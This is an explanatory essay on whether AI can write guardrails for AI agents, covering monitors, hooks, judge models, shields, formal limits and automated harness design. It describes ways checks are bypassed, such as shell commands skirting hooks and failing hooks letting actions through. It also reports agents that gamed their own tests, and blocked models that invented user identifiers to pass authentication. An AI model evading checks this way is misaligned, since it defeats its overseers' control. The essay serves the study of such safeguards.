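# Can AI write the guardrails for other AI? Automated design of AI systems and the checking of generated safeguards

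## What guardrails are and what it means for AI to write them

A guardrail is a mechanism for stopping an AI system from taking actions that its operator has forbidden. Guardrails range from one line of written instructions to a small program that inspects every request before it goes out. They matter most where companies connect language models, the systems behind chatbots, to other software. A chatbot that only produces text can mislead or offend, but a model with access to a mail account or a customer database can also send messages, delete records and make payments, some of which can't be undone.

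AI systems now write a good deal of ordinary software, and guardrails are often software too, which raises the question of whether AI could write them. Writing a guardrail can mean several different jobs, with very different risks.

### An office agent and one rule

Suppose a company connects a language model to its staff email, calendar and shared files. An employee asks the model to send the minutes of yesterday's meeting to everyone who attended. The model finds the minutes, looks up the attendees, drafts a message and sends it. The company has set one rule, which is that the system must never send email outside the company.

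A model working in this way is an *agent*, a language model that acts through tools. The model only produces text, but some of that text is a request, such as "send mail" with a list of recipients and a body. The software around the model carries out the request, appends the result to the text the model works from, and runs the model again. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes general-purpose agents, which have broad tools such as a command line or a web browser, from domain-specific agents, which have a bounded set of tasks and only the tools those tasks need. The office agent is domain-specific if it has only mail, calendar and files, and adding a command line would make the mail rule much harder to enforce.

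The surrounding software is the *harness*. Anthropic's *Glossary* for Claude Code, the company's programming agent, puts the relation simply: Claude Code is the harness and Claude is the model inside it. Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, traces the word back to the straps that tie a draught horse to a cart, and proposes four conditions that a system must meet to deserve it:

- a loop of reasoning, action and observation
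- an interface to tools
- some management of what text the model receives
- at least one control that does not depend on the model's obedience

The last condition is stricter than everyday usage. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026), for instance, lists safety permissions as one of a harness's many jobs, along with memory, retries and budgets.

A *policy* is the set of rules an agent must obey, written in plain language or in code. The office agent's policy has one rule, which the agent could break because of an attack or by accident. An outsider might send the company a message with hidden instructions to forward the salary file, an attack known as prompt injection. Or the agent might pick the wrong Maria from the address book, the one who works for a supplier. Engineers usually treat attacks as a security problem and accidents as a safety problem, but Hong and colleagues point out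 that the same written constraint can help prevent both.

They also distinguish verifiable rules from goals. "Do not share anything sensitive" is a goal, because "sensitive" is undefined. "Never send mail outside the company" is much easier to check against a record of the agent's actions, though not as easy as it looks.

### Three ways to impose the rule

The easiest way is to put the sentence in the prompt, the standing text that the model receives before each task. This takes a minute and needs no engineering. Because the model understands language, it can also apply the sentence to cases that its author never listed. But there is no guarantee that the model will follow it. Claude Code users keep such sentences in an instruction file, and Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* describes the file's contents as "context, not enforced configuration". Short, specific instructions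 work better than long, vague ones, and when two rules conflict, the model may follow either. The hidden instructions in an outsider's mail also reach the model as text, alongside the company's own sentence.

A company could instead have a second model judge each message before the agent sends it. The judge receives the draft, the recipients and the rule, and returns a verdict. Anthropic ships a version of this in Claude Code called auto mode, in which a separate classifier reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. According to Anthropic, the harness strips tool results from the classifier's input so that hostile text in a file or web page cannot manipulate it directly. A judge can catch violations that a list of addresses would miss, such as a message asking a colleague to pass the attachment on to a client. But the judge is also a trained model, so it will sometimes let a forbidden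 message through and sometimes stop a harmless one. Refusing actions that the policy permits is called *over-blocking*, and an agent that does it too often is useless for office work.

The remaining way is a check in code. Before the harness carries out a send request, a short program compares each recipient address with the company's mail domain. If any address is outside that domain, the program blocks the request. A program that receives each proposed action and allows or blocks it before it takes effect is a *runtime monitor*. Claude Code supports this through "hooks", commands that run at fixed points in the agent's work. Anthropic's *Automate actions with hooks* describes one that protects certain files. The harness sends the script a description of the model's requested edit, and the script compares the file path with a list. The script can cancel the edit by returning a particular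 exit code. The model then receives a reason and can try something else.

If the code for such a check is right, no request that passes through it will reach an outside address, whatever the model produced or an attacker wrote. But this guarantee doesn't cover actions that bypass the check. Anthropic's guide warns that Claude can still change the protected files with shell commands, which the script never receives. Similarly, an office agent with a command line could send mail from a script, and the check on the mail tool would never run. Security engineers call the missing property complete mediation, which means that every route to the forbidden action must go through the check. The check itself can also fail. On most events, a Claude Code hook that crashes instead of returning the blocking code lets the action proceed, unless someone has configured it to block on failure.

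A check in code need not be a list of addresses. Hong and colleagues catalogue six types, and all of them have a counterpart in the mail example:

| Type of check | What it would do for the office agent |
|---|---|
| API validation | Compare every recipient with the company's domain before sending |
| Schema constraint | Reject any model output that is neither a well-formed tool request nor a reply to the user |
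| Temporal logic | Block sending until a lookup in the staff directory has succeeded |
| Information flow | Keep text from the salary file out of any outgoing message |
| User confirmation | Have the harness, rather than the model, show the recipients to a person and wait for a yes |
| Response template | Show the user a fixed notice after sending, in place of the model's own account |

### Neural and symbolic guardrails

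The judge model is a *neural guardrail*, and its verdict is probabilistic because it comes from a trained model. The address check is a *symbolic guardrail*, which applies explicit rules in code that people can analyse and sometimes prove correct. Hong and colleagues describe this as a contrast between inductive and deductive methods. An inductive safeguard has worked on the cases so far and will probably work on the next, whereas a deductive one rules an action out by logic. The sentence in the prompt is also a neural safeguard, since the agent's own model interprets it. So is safety training, which builds the restraint into the model itself.

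Hong and colleagues classify a check as probabilistic if a language model helped write its code. This seems to confuse how the check was written with how it runs. Once a model has written the address check, the check runs as ordinary code. It gives the same answer to the same request every time, and an engineer can read it. It makes more sense to call the check symbolic and ask separately whether it is the right check. Their worry still applies, however, because enforcing a rule without exception doesn't help if the rule is wrong.

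### Specifications, tests, proofs and oracles

Saying that a check is "right" takes some vocabulary. Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, borrow a scheme from requirements engineering that separates four things. For the office agent they might look like this:

- The requirement *R* is what the company wants: no message from the agent reaches anyone who does not work there.
- The *specification* *S* is a precise statement of what the software must do: carry out a send request only if every address in the recipient, copy and blind-copy fields belongs to the company's mail domain.
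- The assumptions *W* concern the world around the software: every address in that domain leads to employees and to nobody else.
- The program *P* is the check itself.

Two conditions then have to hold, where the symbol ⊨ means "guarantees":

*S* ∧ *W* ⊨ *R*  and  *P* ⊨ *S*

The program must satisfy the specification, and the specification must deliver what the company wanted, given how the world is.

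*Testing* addresses the condition *P* ⊨ *S* by trying examples. An engineer gives the check a colleague's address and a stranger's, and sees whether it allows the first and blocks the second. Tests take little effort and find many faults, but they cover only the inputs that somebody thought of. Suppose the code checks only whether an address ends in the letters of the company's domain. It passes both tests, but it also allows mail to an outsider who has registered a longer domain with the same ending.

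*Formal verification* replaces examples with a proof that the program meets its specification for every permitted input, and a computer checks each step of that proof. The faulty code has no such proof, so attempting one would expose the fault. The proof does not establish the other condition, that *W* is true. If the company keeps a mailing list called "partners" at an internal address, and half of its subscribers work elsewhere, then *W* is false, and mail to that list leaves the company even if the check is perfect.

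Every test also needs an *oracle*, a way to determine whether the result is correct. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) explains this with a function that reports whether a year is a leap year. If the function returns "no" for 1900, checking that answer requires knowing that century years are not leap years unless they divide by 400. That knowledge can come from a written specification, a person, a second program, an earlier version of the program, its current code or what a model absorbed in training. The paper argues that the source limits how far the verdict can be trusted, and presents this as a conceptual claim rather than a measured one. The label "LLM as a judge" describes how a verdict was produced but doesn't identify what supports it.

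### What AI might write

AI could write the code that enforces a rule that a person has set. For example, a person states that the agent must not send mail outside the company, and a model writes the code that checks recipients' addresses. This already happens in a small way. Anthropic tells users that they can describe the hook they want and have Claude write it.

AI could also write the *rule itself*. Companies rarely start with precise rules; they have design documents, half-remembered conventions and a general wish to avoid embarrassment. Claude Code has a command that makes Claude read a project and draft its instruction file. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Kholkar and Ahuja, 2025) goes further. It describes a system in which one model extracts security rules from design documents, another double-checks each rule, and the system turns the result into instructions for a judge model. Security engineers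 approve the draft, reject it or ask for changes before it goes live. Kholkar and Ahuja use the term "policy-to-practice" gap for the difficulty of turning a rule that is easy to write in English into something a machine enforces reliably.

Finally, AI could write the *test* that decides whether the rule works: the sample messages, the attacks and, above all, the expected verdicts. (Where the safeguard sits inside the model, the thing to write is a training method. An AI agent that proposes, runs and evaluates such methods is an *automated alignment researcher*. It faces the same choice between scoring its own work and leaving that to something else.)

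Of these jobs, testing matters most, because it is how anyone would discover a mistake in the code or the rule. In the partners list example, suppose one AI system does every job and takes "outside the company" to mean "at an address outside the company's domain". It writes a specification with that meaning, code that meets the specification, and tests, one of which sends a message to the partners list and expects the check to allow it. The test passes, even though mail to the list breaks the rule. A formal proof would also succeed, because it can only compare the code with the specification it was given.

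Engineers call this a common-mode failure, in which parts that ought to catch each other's faults fail together because they share a cause. Sion and April describe it using an interpretation *Ŝ* that differs from the true *S*. If the program and its tests both derive from *Ŝ*, they match each other but are both wrong. *Can Code Specify a System Precisely Enough to Formally Verify It?* (2026) recounts an audit of payment software against a simulated version of the payment provider. The software and the simulator came from the same author and model lineage, and they used the same form of reply. When someone finally tried the provider's own test service, it did not produce that form. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) reports similar cases in engineering calculations.

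A builder's own tests can mislead in ways other than a shared misreading. *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026) observes that a tester with no statement of the intended behaviour has to guess it, and so either misses faults or rejects correct code. If the tester takes its expectations from the code itself, the tests record what the code does, including its faults. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) notes this tendency in model-written tests. And when an agent keeps revising its work until the tests pass, passing them becomes its goal. Sion and April define the damage as an evaluation gap, which is the probability of passing the visible tests minus the probability of passing hidden ones drawn from the same specification. This is why it is useful to have a *held-out test*, one that the system being improved never saw and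 was never scored on.

The obvious remedy is to add something independent, but opinions differ on what is independent enough. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that an executable specification breaks the circle by giving the check a reference outside the model's training. That holds if a person wrote the specification, or at least understood it, but is less clear if the model wrote it too. Mughal and Bilal care more about whether a specification can be inspected than about who wrote it, which is reasonable as long as somebody does inspect it.

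Sion and April argue that giving the tests to a second AI agent helps only if that agent does not read the first one's code or reasoning, and that even then two copies of the same model may share blind spots. They propose that, before any code is written, a person approve a list of what must be demonstrated. For the office agent, one item might require that no message reach an outside reader through a mailing list. A person who knows the firm could well think of this requirement, but it is less clear how a model would, unless someone had shown it the subscriber list.

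The first question is whether AI can write guardrails that work. A guardrail works if it keeps the *attack success rate* low, meaning the share of attempted attacks that make the agent do what the attacker wants, and causes little over-blocking. The second condition matters because an agent could satisfy the company's rule by sending no mail at all. The second question is how anyone would know that a guardrail works, if the evidence may come from the same system that wrote it.

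## What theory says can be enforced and proved

A theorem from 1953 shows that no program can correctly determine, for every piece of software, whether that software could ever do something forbidden. With such a program, a company could have verified the checks that an AI system wrote, and the agent too, without relying on tests. The theorem doesn't prove that nobody can make AI safe, though people sometimes cite it as if it did. Some less famous results are more useful for guardrails because they show which rules a monitor can enforce and what a guarantee depends on.

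### Rice's theorem

The impossibility goes back to the *halting problem*, the task of determining whether a given program will eventually finish or run forever on a given input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this correctly in every case. If one could, a programmer could write a second program that runs the first on its own code. The second program would then loop forever if the verdict was "finishes" and stop if the verdict was "runs forever", so the verdict would be wrong either way.

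In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result from halting to behaviour in general. A property is *behavioural* if it depends on what a program does rather than how its code looks, and *non-trivial* if some programs have it and others lack it. By Rice's theorem, no program can decide a non-trivial behavioural property correctly for all programs. For example, whether a program ever mails an outsider is undecidable, while whether it is shorter than 100 lines is easy to decide because that concerns only the code.

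The proof turns any such decision program into a solution of the halting problem. Suppose *D* correctly determines, for every program, whether it ever mails an outsider. To find out whether some program *T* finishes on input *I*, build a new program *B* that does two things in order:

1. It runs *T* on *I*, cut off from the outside world so that nothing *T* does has any effect.
2. It mails an outsider.

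*B* reaches step 2 only if *T* finishes, so *D*'s verdict on *B* also settles whether *T* halts, which Turing proved no program can do in general. The same argument extends beyond mail to any behavioural property that some programs have and others lack. If an endlessly looping program lacks the property, step 2 can imitate a program that has it. If the looping program has the property, the argument works for the opposite property.

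Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, restate this for AI models. They imagine a verifier that reads a model's code and certifies that all its outputs are acceptable. An adversary then builds a model that runs the verifier on the model's own code and produces a forbidden output exactly when the verifier approves. The paper also considers the reply that real computers have finite memory, which makes the problem decidable in principle by checking every state. Brute force is still hopeless, because a machine with *M* bits of memory has 2<sup>*M*</sup> states, and checking them would take a far larger computer, whose own properties would then need checking.

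These limits apply to a procedure that must handle *every* program. Some individual programs can still be proved safe. The address check from the office example is a few lines long, and an engineer could prove that it never approves an outside address. A checker also doesn't have to decide every case. It can approve a program only when it finds a proof that the program obeys the rule, and reject everything else. Such a checker never approves a program that breaks the rule, and Rice's theorem implies only that it will reject some programs that obey it.

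A program might search for an even number above 2 that isn't the sum of two primes, and mail an outsider if it finds one. Most mathematicians believe no such number exists, which would make the program harmless, but nobody has proved it. A checker that requires proof of safety would reject the program, and the company would lose nothing. Compilers for many programming languages already reject any program they cannot show to be free of certain errors.

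Whoever writes a guardrail, whether a person or an AI, can choose to write one that is easy to prove correct. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) describes proof-carrying code, in which the supplier of a program also supplies a proof that it obeys a given rule. The recipient's computer checks the proof before running the program. Finding a proof can be very hard, but checking one is mechanical, so the recipient doesn't need to trust the supplier. *Tether* (2026) applies this approach to the policy of an agent monitor, with a language model proposing the proof and the proof assistant Lean checking it.

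### Can anyone contain a superintelligence?

The best-known application of Rice's theorem to AI is far more pessimistic. In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues consider a hypothetical machine far more intelligent than any human. They argue that containing it would require a function that takes the machine's program and its input and determines whether running the program on that input will harm humans. They prove that this function is impossible using the construction above, with an explicit "harm humans" routine in place of the mail.

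The argument so far covers only arbitrary programs. To extend it to superintelligence, they assume that such a machine must be able to run any program on any input, so predicting its behaviour includes predicting the behaviour of those programs. They set formal verification aside because it works for restricted classes of programs, such as train scheduling software, whereas a superintelligence would run unrestricted code and have the state of the world as its input. They allow for approximate solutions, which they say would leave an error rate that is arbitrarily small but never zero.

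Within weeks, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge (CSER) published a reply. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) accepts the theorem but rejects the conclusion. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Engineers likewise study particular programs, which they can write to be easier to analyse. Developers could also avoid the extra assumption by building an AI that does not execute arbitrary subroutines. CSER adds that complex programs may still be unpredictable in practice, which it regards as a serious source of risk.

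I think CSER is right about the logic. The concession about error rates is too pessimistic, since a checker that can reject whatever it fails to prove need not make any dangerous errors. But the remark about arbitrary subroutines is less convincing now that programming agents write and run new programs all day, which is close to what Alfonseca and colleagues assumed.

A company can stop those programs from sending mail without predicting what they will do, by running them on a machine with no network connection. The 2016 preprint of *Superintelligence cannot be contained* called total isolation an extreme outcome because it could forfeit the benefits of the technology. That objection is fair for a fully isolated machine, but a company can close one route and leave others open.

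Melo and colleagues also restrict a model's outputs rather than trying to predict or verify its behavior. A judge function checks each output, and a harmless default replaces any output that fails. This works for any model whose computation is guaranteed to finish. A single pass through a neural network always finishes, but an agent runs its model in a loop that may not, so they propose capping the number of steps. The method assumes that someone can write the judge function, which they admit is the main practical difficulty.

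### Rules that a monitor can enforce

Schneider worked out which rules a runtime monitor could enforce if its code were perfect and it could halt a program before any step. The analysis covers a broad class of mechanisms that includes firewalls and most operating-system protections. Such a monitor has a record of the run so far, but no information about what the program will do later or what it would have done in other circumstances.

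He found that these monitors can enforce only *safety properties*. The term is technical and comes from Leslie Lamport, who used it for rules of the form "no bad thing ever happens". To make it exact, treat a run as a sequence of steps σ, finite or infinite, and write σ[..i] for its first i steps, which is a finite prefix. Let Γ be the set of runs that the rule permits. Then Γ is a safety property if

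σ ∉ Γ ⇒ ∃i ∀τ: σ[..i]τ ∉ Γ

In words, every forbidden run reaches a point after which no continuation τ could make it acceptable. The restriction is needed because a monitor has to stop a run after finitely many steps, based on those steps alone. If a forbidden run never reached such a point, some continuation could always make it acceptable, and there would never be grounds for stopping it.

Schneider's standard example of an enforceable rule is that a program must not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs one bit of memory. It starts in the state "no file read", moves to "file read" at the first read, and then rejects every send. For the office agent, the rule might be that the agent must not send mail after it has opened the salary file.

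No finite prefix of a run can break the rule that every customer complaint eventually gets a reply, because an agent that hasn't replied by Friday may still reply on Monday. Adding a deadline turns the rule into a safety property, since it is violated when the deadline passes without a reply. But Schneider points out that the rule still can't be enforced if the deadline is in real time. A monitor can halt the agent, but that doesn't keep the deadline from passing or produce the reply.

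The rule that outsiders must learn nothing about salaries from the agent's mail raises a different problem. Suppose the agent writes to a supplier, "We can't meet this week." There is no leak if the agent would have written the same sentence whatever numbers the salary file contained. But if it proposes a meeting only when the payroll is below some figure, the supplier can learn something from an innocent-looking message. Checking for a leak therefore requires comparing runs, and the monitor has only one. Security researchers call rules of this kind *information flow* policies.

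Companies can still protect the salary file by enforcing a stricter rule. If the agent can't send any mail after opening the file, it can't leak the file's contents by mail, but it also can't send the minutes of yesterday's meeting. Schneider notes that enforcing a stricter rule always enforces the weaker one it implies, and that the strictest rule permits nothing at all.

His analysis implies that when several monitors run together and each can only block, the combination enforces all their rules at once. This is encouraging for guardrails written by AI, because adding a bad one can't let through anything the existing monitors would stop, though it may do nothing or block too much. Replacing a good monitor with a generated one, however, could let through things the original would have stopped.

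Two of his assumptions are easy to violate with agents. The monitor must be isolated from the program it controls, but an agent that can edit the file containing its own checks breaks that isolation. The monitor also needs complete mediation, so the rule's definition of "Send" has to cover every way of sending a message. Newer designs place the monitor where the agent calls its tools, which makes such definitions easier to write. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), for example, rules can refer to which model call produced a message and which approvals support an action.

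### When a trained model supplies the verdict

Schneider's monitors apply exact tests, such as whether a step is a file read. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) extends the theory to agents that send email and move money, and asks what changes when part of a rule needs judgement. One of his example rules caps the total an agent may transfer to any recipient in a day, and another forbids sending anything after the user withdraws access. Code can check both exactly. A third rule forbids mailing personal data to anyone who isn't on an approved list, but only a fallible judge can decide whether a message "contains personal data".

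For the exact rules, Ray's result is close to Schneider's. A gate that must allow or block each action before it takes effect can enforce safety properties if it can track the relevant history. Ray also shows how irreversible actions limit what such a gate can enforce. Suppose every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation. A monitor could enforce this rule if it could hold the payment until the confirmation arrived and then release both. A gate that must decide on the payment immediately can't enforce it, because it can't recall money already sent, and blocking the payment would disrupt agents that were about to confirm.

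For the rule that needs a judge, the guarantee is statistical. For any given rate of missed violations, the information available to the judge sets a minimum rate of false blocks. Ray takes this limit from a classical result in statistics, and no wrapper or committee of judges using the same information can beat it. A company can calibrate the judge on past violations and obtain a certificate that the judge will miss at most a chosen share of future ones. The certificate assumes that future violations resemble past ones, which an attacker will try to prevent. Sometimes the judge can meet the certificate's limit only by blocking everything.

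Blocking an action also changes what the agent does next, so error rates measured on unguarded runs may not hold once the guardrail is in place. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, reports measurements in which blocked models found other unsafe paths and invented user identifiers to get past authentication checks. It also notes that runtime monitors mostly give guarantees for one step or a short horizon. An action can be harmless in itself and still leave the agent in a position where every way of continuing is bad.

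### Shields

Control engineers deal with this by working out in advance which situations are still recoverable. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) applied the idea to hardware designs too complex to verify in full. Its method takes a small set of critical properties and automatically constructs a *shield*, a component that monitors the design's inputs and outputs and corrects an output only when necessary. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) extended shields to systems that learn by trial, error and reward. Software has therefore been writing guardrails without a language model for at least a decade, with a proof that each one obeys its specification.

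For example, a battery-powered robot moves along a track with a charger at one end. Each step, in either direction, uses one unit of charge. The rule is that the robot must never run out of charge away from the charger.

A program can compute the safe states by elimination. It first deletes every state that already breaks the rule, meaning charge 0 at a distance of 1 or more. Then it deletes each state from which every available step leads to a deleted state. With charge 1 at distance 2, for example, a step towards the charger gives charge 0 at distance 1, and a step away gives charge 0 at distance 3, so the program deletes this state. The next round deletes charge 2 at distance 3, and so on until a round deletes nothing. In the remaining states, the charge is at least the distance to the charger, so the robot can always get home.

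The shield then blocks every step that would leave this set:

| Charge and distance now | Proposed step | Charge and distance after | Shield's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 4 | away | 5 and 5 | allow |
| 5 and 4 | away | 4 and 5 | block |
| 4 and 4 | away | 3 and 5 | block |
| 4 and 4 | towards | 3 and 3 | allow |

A simpler monitor that checks only whether the next step will empty the battery would wrongly allow the step in the third row, since three units are left. It would keep allowing steps away from the charger until the battery had too little charge to return.

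The shield works regardless of how the robot chooses its steps. This makes it very attractive for AI, because the robot's controller can be a neural network that nobody understands. According to Alshiekh and colleagues, the shielded learners in their experiments did at least as well as unshielded ones, and often learned better. The main drawback, they say, is that the shield needs an approximate model of when each action is unsafe.

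The battery example also shows what happens when the model is wrong. Suppose each step actually uses 2 units of charge, perhaps because the robot is carrying a load. At charge 4 and distance 4, the shield classifies the robot as safe and lets it head for the charger. After one step the robot is at charge 2 and distance 3, and after the next its battery is empty at distance 2. The elimination and the shield's code were both correct, but the guarantee depended on an assumption about the world, like the one about internal mailing lists in the office example.

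### Shields for language-model agents

An agent that shops or drives has no neat table of states. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2026), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, therefore train a model to approximate the safe set. They start from a *margin*, a number that measures how far the situation is from failure. For a shopping agent it is the budget minus the total in the cart. The value of a situation is the smallest margin that will occur from then on if the agent does its best to stay safe:

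V = max over policies of (min over time of the margin)

("Policy" here means a way of choosing actions, as in control theory.) If V is at least zero, the agent can still avoid failure. The researchers train a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, to estimate V from text descriptions and to propose a safe action when the agent's own choice looks dangerous. They train it on simulated outcomes, such as collisions, rather than human labels for good and bad text.

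They argue that most guardrails for language models lack the second part. Refusing to answer is often a safe default for a chatbot, but a driving agent that refuses to steer will hit the obstacle. The office agent is more like the chatbot, because holding back an email rarely does much damage.

Pandya and colleagues tested their guardrail in simulated driving, where it controlled the car from text alone. It reached the goal safely in 77.3% of runs and failed in 18.8%. A reference version with direct access to the car's true position succeeded in 85.2% and failed in 13.2%. General-purpose models given only a prompt did far worse, with GPT-5 at its minimal reasoning setting succeeding in 39.5%. Those models date from 2024 and 2025, so their results are weak evidence of what current models could do.

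The monitor's errors are more informative than the success rates. It almost never flagged an action from which recovery was possible, but it flagged only 56% of the actions after which its own recovery policy failed, so it overestimated its ability to recover. The word "guardrail" covers both learned shields like this one and exactly computed shields, which cannot make this mistake if their model is right.

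Pandya and colleagues also compared it with a version of LlamaGuard, a safety classifier, which they trained to recognise actions that cause failure at the very next step. The classifier had the lowest failure rate when protecting other driving agents, but only because it ended the simulation when it detected danger. It didn't raise the share of runs that reached the goal. Adding a good recovery policy hardly helped because, as in the empty-battery problem, the classifier detected danger too late for any recovery to work.

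The shopping test had a $50 budget and a limited number of chances to remove items before checkout. The guardrail succeeded from seven of eight starting carts, as did GPT-4o with a prompt, while the small Llama models succeeded from four or five. Eight carts are too few to conclude much. In another test, the guardrail advised a simulated human driver, and intervening when needed raised the safe success rate from 44.9% to 64.2%. When the driver followed only advice that sounded urgent, the rate rose from 26.4% to 41.6%. For this test, the researchers gave the guardrail the correct steering action, so it only had to find persuasive words.

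The paper lists two limitations: training needs a reliable simulator, and the guardrail serves one fixed specification. Many office tasks have no such simulator. A shopping cart's total measures spending, but no comparable number measures how close an email is to embarrassing the company.

### Checkers that share the writer's faults

Computer science has two classic warnings about relying on a second pair of eyes to catch a wrong assumption.

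Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, gave the first in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. A compiler translates the source code that people read into the machine code that computers run. The compiler is itself a program, usually translated by an earlier version of itself. Thompson altered a compiler so that it inserted a secret password whenever it translated the login program. He then altered it to insert both alterations whenever it translated a *compiler*. After compiling the altered source once, he could restore the original. Anyone who read the source of the login program or the compiler would find nothing wrong, but every new compiler built with the altered one would contain both alterations.

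A company may read every line of a generated guardrail and still depend on tools it hasn't examined, some of which AI may also have written. David Wheeler later worked out a defence against compilers that secretly insert malicious code, called diverse double-compiling. An engineer compiles the suspect compiler's source with an unrelated second compiler, uses the result to compile the same source again, and compares the output bit by bit with the suspect compiler. A match rules out the hidden code unless the second compiler inserts it too.

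John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Engineers had hoped to make critical software reliable by having several teams each write a version and letting the versions vote. If failures were independent, two versions would rarely fail on the same input. In their 1986 experiment, students at two universities worked from one specification to write 27 versions of a program that decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. After each version had passed 200 tests, Knight and Leveson ran all of them on a million random inputs.

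Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on slightly under 1% of inputs. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, roughly ten times as many as expected if failures were independent, and eight versions failed on two of those inputs. Some parts of the problem were hard, and different students went wrong in the same places without copying from each other. The experiment covered one problem and one group of students, and Knight and Leveson did not claim that multiple versions are useless, only that the assumption of independence needs testing.

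Suppose an AI system writes 10,000 rules and gets 5% of them wrong, and a second system reviews them. If the reviewer misses 5% of the 500 faulty rules, 25 survive, or 0.25% of the total. But if the reviewer learned from much the same text as the writer and shares its misunderstandings, it might miss 60% of this writer's errors. Then 300 faulty rules survive, or 3% of the total, and the company may believe that review removed nearly all of the faults when it removed only 40%.

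The company could easily make this mistake, because the reviewer might really miss only 5% of errors on a public test set. But the company needs to know how often the reviewer misses the writer's own mistakes, and someone has to find those mistakes by other means to measure that. The same difficulty arises when AI agents review safety research done by other AI agents.

Unlike other reviewers, a proof checker applies fixed logical rules, so it doesn't matter whether a person, a careless model or a hostile one wrote the proof. As long as the checker is sound, shared misunderstandings can't make it accept an invalid proof. However, the specification and the assumptions about the world can still contain errors from those misunderstandings, as with the partners list.

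### Guaranteed safe AI

One research programme tries to make all of these ingredients explicit. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues published in 2024, has well-known co-authors including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They propose that developers of AI systems for high-stakes uses supply three things:

- a **world model**, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings
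- a **safety specification**, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable
- a **verifier**, which produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in that world model

For the robot, the world model is that each step uses one unit of charge, the specification is that the battery never runs out away from the charger, and the verifier is the elimination procedure together with a proof that the shield keeps the robot in the remaining states. The programme allows weaker versions of each part, including guarantees that hold with a stated probability. Ray counts much of the recent work on agent guardrails as an instance of the programme. That seems generous to me, because a check on tool calls usually comes with only a limited model of what happens after the call.

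The main objection is that the world model may leave out the thing that goes wrong. Nobody has equations for how a customer will react to a message, or for what a new molecule will do in a human body. A proof gives no protection against a failure the model omits, and it may make people less careful. For a similar reason, Alfonseca and colleagues dismissed formal verification for machines that take in the state of the world.

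The proponents reply that a world model needs only enough detail for the specification at hand, and that it can allow for ignorance by covering a range of possibilities. If an engineer doesn't know whether a step uses 1 or 2 units of charge, the model can permit either. The elimination procedure then keeps only states where the charge is at least twice the distance to the charger, and the guarantee holds in both cases. The drawback is over-blocking, since the robot can now go only about half as far from its charger on a full battery. The proponents also suggest using AI to help build the models and having people review the result.

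Their answer also includes comparing the model's predictions with what happens, and handing control to a simpler, safer system when the two diverge. In the battery example, this would work only if the robot kept some charge in reserve. A robot that sets out for home with charge 4 at distance 4 can detect after one step that each step uses 2 units of charge, but by then it can't get back, because it would have needed to start with charge 8.

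For batteries, engineers can measure the worst case and add a reserve to cover it. I don't know of any comparable bound for what people will do after reading an email. In such settings, it is more practical to restrict what the agent can do, because the guarantee then needs only a model of the mail system, not of everyone who receives mail.

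## Experiments in which AI writes the software around an AI agent

Researchers have had language models write harnesses since 2024, and the results often beat hand-written harnesses on benchmarks. In most of these experiments, the only goal was a higher task score, so they don't show that AI can write good guardrails. *AutoHarness* (Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the office agent's mail rule, because it had a model write the code that checks whether its own moves in a game are legal. The generated checks stopped most illegal moves, but the experiment didn't measure how many legal moves they rejected.

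### How the search works

The experiments follow the same loop. A language model, often called the proposer, writes the code for a harness. An evaluator runs an agent in that harness on a set of tasks and computes a score. The proposer then receives the results and writes another version, and the loop repeats until the budget runs out. The model inside the harness does not change, so any improvement comes from the software around it.

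Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Harness*, write the goal as a formula:

H* = arg max<sub>H</sub> E[ r(τ, x) ]

Here x is a task, τ is the record of what the agent did on that task in harness H, and r is the score for that record. The best harness, H*, is the one with the highest average score. The score has to reflect everything the researchers want from a harness, because nothing else guides the search.

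Hu, Lu and Clune named the field in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (2024). Earlier methods mostly varied an agent's prompts, whereas Hu and colleagues let a model write the whole agent as a Python program. Since Python can express any computation, the search could in principle reach every possible design, including those without safeguards.

The proposer was GPT-4, which started from a framework of under 100 lines and an archive of known designs. In each round, it described a new idea, implemented it and reviewed its own draft twice for novelty. The evaluator then ran the new agent on validation questions. If the code crashed, GPT-4 had up to five attempts to repair it. The design and its score then went into the archive. The agents ran on the weaker GPT-3.5 to save money.

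After 30 rounds, Hu and colleagues tested the discovered agents on separate questions. The best one scored 53.4% on a set of maths problems, against 39.0% for the best hand-designed agent. On reading comprehension it scored 79.4 out of 100, against 65.8. On graduate-level science questions the gap was only 3 points, within the margin of error. They suggest that GPT-3.5 lacked the knowledge to answer those questions, and a better harness can't supply it.

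They list safety, cost and speed among the things an evaluator could score, but they optimised only performance. As precautions outside the search, they ran the generated code in isolated containers and inspected it by hand. They also argue that automated design could make agents safer, because it produces explicit workflows that people can audit. That is an advantage over changing a model's weights, but only if someone reads the code. Their agents answered one question at a time, so the agents had little opportunity to do anything a company would forbid.

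### Searching over whole harnesses

By 2026 the proposers were much better at programming. In Meta-Harness, the proposer is Claude Code running the model Opus 4.6. It uses ordinary command-line tools to search a folder containing the code, scores and full execution logs of every earlier candidate. In the most demanding experiment, it read a median of 82 files per round. A typical run tests about 60 harnesses and takes a few hours.

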